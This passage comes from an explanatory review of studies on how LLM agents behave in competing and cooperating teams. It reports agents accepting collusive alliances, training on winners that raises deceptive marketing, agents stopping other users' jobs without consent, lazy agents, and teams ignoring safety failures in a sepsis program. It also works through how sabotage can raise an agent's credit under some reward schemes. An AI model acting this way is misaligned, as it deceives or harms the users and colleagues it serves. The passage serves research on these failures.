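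Small changes in wording altered these decisions. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, both models that had refused it accepted in roughly half of cases or more. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were just as sensitive to how the offer was described. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%.

The stated goal mattered for some models. Without an instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of one form of alliance fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted another. All eight openly available models accepted or refused exactly as before, so the offer itself seems to have been enough for them. A model may treat an optional advantage in a game as something players are meant to use, which would be role-play, but its choice still affected the other players in the game. On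 a scale where 1 means equal rewards, equality fell from 0.74 without an alliance to between 0.60 and 0.69 with one in a game of bluffing, and from 0.94 to between 0.67 and 0.79 in a game about a shared resource.

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an openly unfair offer may still accept the same advantage when it is described differently. A single acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how willing a model is to collude.

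### What changes when models train on winning?

Researchers can study competition by training a model on the winning entries instead of describing a competition in its instructions. El and Zou had one model write two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty simulated readers chose the version they preferred, and the model then trained on the winner. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches to the original model's, in 56% of 925 comparisons.

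The headline figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both concern Llama 3.1 8B but come from different training methods. Training on winning pitches alone raised sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%. Training the model to predict the readers' comments as well raised sales by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

False information in Qwen3-8B's social media posts had the largest relative increase, from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Deception in Qwen's sales pitches also rose, from 0.91% to 1.43%, after training on winning pitches, although the pitches won hardly more often than before. These comparisons are with the untrained models, so some of the change may come from the additional training itself rather than from the readers' preferences.

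None of this deception is sabotage, because each draft competed by appealing to readers and neither could alter the other. Attempts also cannot alter one another in group-relative training. Like ArenaRL, this method compares one model's attempts at a task, but it rewards each attempt by how far its score exceeds the group's average. An attempt would therefore gain if another's score fell. Suppose four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the best attempt receives a reward of 0.3. If something reduced the second score to zero, the average would fall to 0.4 and the best attempt's reward would rise to 0.4.

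This is relative pay, so it would reward an attempt for harming the others. But training can only reinforce what an attempt does, and when attempts run separately, none can lower another's score, so there is no sabotage to reinforce.

Relative rewards can encourage sabotage if a model's attempts can affect one another, for example because they share files, exchange messages or grade each other's work. If one attempt deleted a shared test file and scored above average as a result, training would make the model more likely to do so again. Attempts are also linked, though more weakly, when a judge reads two answers side by side, since one answer could include claims meant to discredit the other. Developers who use relative rewards can avoid the problem by isolating attempts and scoring them independently.

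Competition can also shape agents that don't know they are competing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents received no feedback and did not know that they had rivals, earned money or could go bankrupt.

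In one market, an agent earned 100 for each answer and paid a fine of 500 for each wrong one, so it had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, there was no fine for wrong answers, but the agent paid 1 for each token, or piece of text, it produced. Accuracy fell to 10% because the surviving agents wrote less and so did less of the working needed to reach the right answer. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, a change that could be due to chance.

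Role-play cannot explain these results, since nothing in the agents' situation suggested a contest. Agents whose habits happened to be profitable stayed in the market, without any agent responding to an incentive. The agents could not interfere with each other, so the experiment does not show whether such selection would favor saboteurs where sabotage is possible.

### One agent for each user

Agents can also hinder each other when there is no prize, because they work for different people who need the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar and group bookings. The teams did worse overall than the single coordinator in all four.

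The gap was widest for the computing budget, which was too small for all the jobs users wanted to run. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

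Runs that included these takeovers usually produced a better total result than other runs of the same scenario, even though the takeovers look like sabotage. An agent that stops a less important job may free up resources for a more important one, which helps its own user and hurts another but can still benefit the group as a whole. An AI model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

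Much of the shortfall had little to do with rivalry. As teams sharing the budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of cases, someone told the agent responsible for the order about this request, but only 47% to 67% of the time did that agent have the message in its working context when it placed the order. Agents overrode the request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half.

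A coordinator has two advantages over a team, since it sees every request and has no single user to favor. Comparing the two doesn't show which advantage matters more, but tests of remedies suggest that information and clear procedures account for a good part of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the bookings were rerun without changes. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order raised the rate to just 47%.

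For the computing budget, by contrast, adding a lead agent helped teams of every size. In the clinic, telling Opus 5 teams to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised their success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Better procedures were enough to close the gap, even though the agents still represented the interests of separate patients.

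## Do AI agents with a shared goal or reward neglect their part?

AI agents that work for the same result have little reason to sabotage each other, but they can still neglect their part. When a developer trains a team on one shared reward, training can reinforce the behavior of an agent that contributed nothing. Agents that share a goal but have no reward at stake sometimes leave problems for someone else to fix.

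### One reward for every agent

Human team members free ride because they split what the team produces. A training reward is a number, so a developer can give the full amount to every agent, and Holmstrom's theorem does not apply. In theory, an agent that receives the whole team reward has a full incentive to do its part.

When agents share a reward, it is difficult to tell which of them earned it. Suppose two agents attempt a problem together four times and succeed twice. Their average score is 0.5, so group-relative training gives both agents +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. If one of them sent a blank message during a success, training makes blank messages more likely.

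Over enough attempts, useful work still earns more reward than sending a blank message. If an agent's work raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it earns 0.1 more on average. But luck makes single attempts vary by much more than that, so it takes about 200 attempts of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. Credit assignment methods try to speed this up by estimating how much each agent contributed.

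In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) classified the rewards in 51 works on agents and teams. Ten used a purely shared reward and 15 mixed several kinds. Only one work in the whole collection explicitly estimated the effect of a single message. The collection is hand-picked, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field.

### How does a lazy agent arise?

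*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied an existing training method called ReMA, in which two agents take turns working on a mathematics problem. The planning agent sets out the steps and the reasoning agent carries them out. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives the reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often sent blank messages or repeated what the planner had written, so the planner did almost all the work.

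Zhang and colleagues measured this laziness by hiding one message from the model and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. If the predictions hardly changed, the hidden message had contributed little. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at the start of training and then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6%.

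Zhang and colleagues attribute lazy agents to the way ReMA corrects for conversation length. It divides each attempt's weight by its number of turns so that long conversations do not dominate training. Each turn in a successful two-turn conversation therefore counts for half, while each turn in an equally successful four-turn conversation counts for a quarter. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so their turns received more reinforcement.

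This explanation is incomplete. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, each turn of a short failed attempt receives a larger penalty than each turn of a long one, although they write that the correction also penalizes short failures less. The correction can therefore favor laziness only if the planner succeeds often enough without help.

Their remedy removes the division by the number of turns. It also rewards messages that influence the next step, averaging over similar messages to reduce the effect of wording. Finally, it lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards the agent if doing so makes the model more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one.

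The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Training method | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents did worse than one until Zhang and colleagues fixed the training. Restoring the length correction or dropping the reward for influence lowered the smaller model's accuracy on all four benchmarks they checked. Some of these benchmarks are small, however. On one with 30 problems, accuracy fell from 20.0% to 13.3%, which is a drop from six correct answers to four.

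An agent could also earn credit for influence that doesn't help, because a confident mistake can change the next message as much as a good idea can. The total reward still includes the reward for the final answer, which discourages this.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

A more direct remedy is to reward each agent for its effect on the result. The marginal contribution reward is

team's result − result the team would have had without that agent.

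An agent that contributes nothing gets no reward, however well its team does. If the agent cannot affect the second term, an action that raises the team's result by 1 also raises the agent's reward by 1, so the agent gains only when the team does. Subtracting that term also removes much of the luck that comes from colleagues' work.

Suppose two agents produce 8 and 6. If the team adds their outputs, the result is 14, so the first agent earns 14 − 6 = 8 and the second earns 14 − 8 = 6. If the team keeps only the better output, as when two agents try to fix the same bug, the result is 8. The first agent then earns 8 − 6 = 2 and the second earns 8 − 8 = 0.

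In the second case, the rewards add up to only 2, although the team produced 8. Shapley credit, which comes from cooperative game theory, always divides the whole result among the agents. Each agent's credit is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. When the team keeps the better output, the first agent adds 8 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, an average of 5. The second agent adds 6 or 0, an average of 3.

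*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) calls this division fair because equal contributors get equal credit and agents that make no difference get none. An agent that makes results worse can receive negative credit. But calculating the division exactly requires the result for every possible subgroup, and a team of ten has 1,024 of them, counting the empty one. Marginal contribution rewards for the same team need only 11 results.

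### Can sabotage raise an agent's credit?

Both rewards depend on an estimate of how colleagues would have done without the agent. An agent that can damage colleagues' work may be able to distort that estimate. Suppose the first agent deletes part of the second's work, cutting its output from 6 to 1. If the developer estimates the result without the first agent by removing that agent's messages from the record, the estimate is 1, because the damage remains. If the developer instead runs the second agent again on its own, the estimate is 6.

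If the team keeps the better output, its result is still 8. The saboteur then earns 8 − 1 = 7 instead of 2 if the calculation uses the damaged output, but still earns 8 − 6 = 2 if it uses the undamaged one.

If the team adds the outputs, sabotage lowers its result from 14 to 9. Subtracting the damaged output from that result gives the saboteur 9 − 1 = 8, the same as before, although the team has lost 5. Subtracting the undamaged output gives the saboteur 9 − 6 = 3, so it bears the whole loss.

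The table adds the figures for Shapley credit. Each cell shows the first agent's reward before and after the sabotage.

| Team's result | Output used for the colleague | Marginal contribution | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better output | Damaged | 2 → 7 | 5 → 7.5 |
| Better output | Undamaged | 2 → 2 | 5 → 5 |
| Sum of outputs | Damaged | 8 → 8 | 8 → 8 |
| Sum of outputs | Undamaged | 8 → 3 | 8 → 5.5 |

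Yang and colleagues argue that sabotage does not increase an agent's share of Shapley credit because it shrinks the total that the agents divide. In the first row, however, the total stays at 8 and the saboteur's credit rises by half. The Shapley formula alone does not prevent this, but their method does because it reruns the remaining agents from the point where the missing agent first acted. The rerun would also have to restore any shared files the saboteur had changed. Yang and colleagues present a theory and leave experiments to later work.

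Basing the reward on undamaged output doesn't always deter sabotage. In the second row, the saboteur destroys a backup and loses nothing because the team's result doesn't include backups. A developer who values backups has to count them in that result.

The reward can also penalize the victim for the sabotage. When the team adds outputs and the developer uses the damaged output, the victim's reward falls from 6 to 1 under both formulas. Training would then discourage whatever the victim was doing, but not the saboteur's behavior.

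Calculating credit from recorded work can discourage sharing too. Suppose the team keeps the better of two outputs, and the second agent, which would have produced 6 alone, copies the first agent's output of 8. Removing the first agent's work from the record still leaves the copy, so the first agent's marginal contribution falls from 2 to 0. Its Shapley credit falls from 5 to 4, while the copier's rises from 3 to 4. The first agent would do better to hide its work, as an employee competing for promotion might. Rerunning the second agent without access to the original prevents this.

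### Credit methods in language-model teams

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and the workers to which it delegates searches. SHARP keeps a shared reward for the right answer and adds individual credit and a reward for valid tool use. To calculate a worker's credit, it masks that worker's part of the record, leaves the other agents' work unchanged, and checks whether the answer would still be right.

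A worker gets a credit of 1 if the team needed it to reach the right answer, −1 if the team failed but would have succeeded without it, and 0 otherwise. This is a marginal contribution reward, although the method's full name mentions Shapley. It takes one extra check per worker in each attempt, far fewer checks than full Shapley credit would take.

SHARP averaged 32.56 across four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best rival, which gave the planner and workers the same reward. On one benchmark, the score was 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner, 48.00 with credit for the workers and 50.76 with both. The share of calls to workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%.

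By this measure, more than 80% of the calls made no difference. Some of those workers may have been useful backups, though. If two workers find the same fact, masking only one of them doesn't change the result, so both get a credit of 0.

The planner's credit depends on the share of workers that the team needed for a right answer, which could discourage checking. Suppose an answer requires two facts and a different worker finds each. The team needs both workers, so the planner gets full credit. If the planner sends a third worker to confirm the first fact, the team could lose either of the two workers who found it, so only one of the three is needed and the planner's credit falls to a third. The shared reward offsets this if checks prevent enough errors.

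SHARP also uses recorded work, so a worker could gain by spoiling a colleague's search and making itself indispensable. Both weaknesses follow from the formulas, but agents may not learn to exploit them.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shared reward and changes only the average with which training compares each agent's reward. Suppose a team uses its search agent in a fifth of its attempts, and succeeds in half of those and in all the others, for an overall success rate of 90%. Ordinary group-relative training subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.3. The search agent then receives +0.33 for a success and −3 for a failure.

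Dr. MAS uses the average and standard deviation from the search agent's own turns. Both are 0.5 here, so the agent receives +1 or −1. Feng and colleagues show that a poorly matched average makes training updates larger and less stable. In one test with three separately trained agents, the team learned to stop using its search agent under ordinary training and reached 28.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% under Dr. MAS and 42.1% for a single agent.

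Feng and colleagues report overall relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from the test in which ordinary training failed. In the other three, accuracy rose by only 1 to 2.4 points.

Dr. MAS needs no extra runs, so it takes less compute than calculating each agent's contribution. But it doesn't identify which agents contributed, and an agent that sends a blank message in a successful run still gets full credit.

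### Neglect without a reward

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found neglect in teams that received no payment or training reward. One manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager gave each coder one part of the work, and the coders could not message each other.

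The instructions set two goals: to treat at least 95% of the patients with sepsis and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test group of 100 people included 28 with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even a program that treated only those 27 would average $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals.

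The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program treated. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team scored 59 points lower than a single agent, but with Sonnet 4.6 it scored only about 1 point lower. The table shows how many points higher each alternative scored than the ordinary team.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both lead and document |
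|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could. This was not free riding for pay, since no agent gained by doing less. Coders in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did. When they saw that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Because they kept to their assigned tasks, nobody looked after the whole program, though keeping to an assigned task is often what a user wants.

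Across the five models, a single agent's average advantage was 24.1 points. It shrank to 3.9 points once the analysis adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not assign those behaviors at random. The AI model that identified the behaviors in the transcripts also had access to each run's result. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, but the result could still have influenced which behaviors it identified.

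The explanation fits a second task less well. Teams built a program to recommend news articles, which was meant to avoid misinformation and attract views. A single agent's average advantage was 12.4 points and fell only to 10.4 after the same adjustment. On this task, the advantage was smallest for Mythos Preview, at about 3 points, and between 12 and 17 points for the other models. A model's results on one task therefore don't reliably predict how its teams will behave on another.

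### Who should be responsible?

The most reliable remedy on the sepsis task combined a safety document, in which the manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve, with a safety lead, a coder who had the authority to change any file to make it safe. This brought every model's score close to or above its single-agent score. On the news task, the same combination only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

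The safety lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead tested the complete program and fixed problems more often, while the document had little effect on either. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. Some teams scored higher on safety than a single agent, but a higher safety score usually also meant treating more people and spending more.

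Review by the manager, the coders or separate reviewers did not reliably close the gap. Asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not solve the problem, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system. A fair judge had made competing agents less aggressive, but these agents were already cooperating and needed someone with the duty and authority to act.

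The remedy also worked in a different kind of task, in which teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically doubtful clients. With Opus 4.1, an AI judge rated the teams' proposals less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised them above the single agent's level. The gaps were smaller with the other models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

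Asking everyone to watch for misconduct can also reduce a team's output. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), four agents prepared soup in a video game, and in some teams one of them had secret instructions to disrupt the work. The others named the culprit in at least 88% of games, but performance did not always recover. Telling agents to identify who was at fault helped against the most damaging type of disruption, but it reduced the output of teams with no disruptive member by 37.5%. A single safety lead may avoid some of this loss by leaving the others free to work.

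### Do agents do less when others are watching?

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether merely mentioning colleagues makes a model do less. In 22,500 runs, three models had to find an identification number by following clues through computer logs. The instructions always included a wrong number as a preliminary guess. In most runs, Shehata and Li also falsely told the models that between one and five other AI models would check the answer.

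Announcing one auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and background text. The exception was GPT-5.4 with one set of texts, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Instructions that named two or more auditors also included the claim that all the auditors had agreed on the wrong number. With two auditors and software problems as the background text, accuracy fell from 100% to 23% for GPT-5.4 and from 100% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed at 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

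Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but conformity explains most of it better. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 23% with two auditors to 37% with five, whereas it should have kept falling if responsibility spread more thinly in a larger group. In many runs, the model followed much of the evidence correctly but then gave the number that the others supposedly preferred. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations because it had no condition with several auditors and no claimed agreement.

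The coders in the sepsis teams often failed to check the complete program, while GPT-5.4 often checked but then deferred to others. A model can avoid one of these problems and still have the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the false answer, but on the news task a team of Sonnet 4.6 agents scored about 14 points lower than one working alone.
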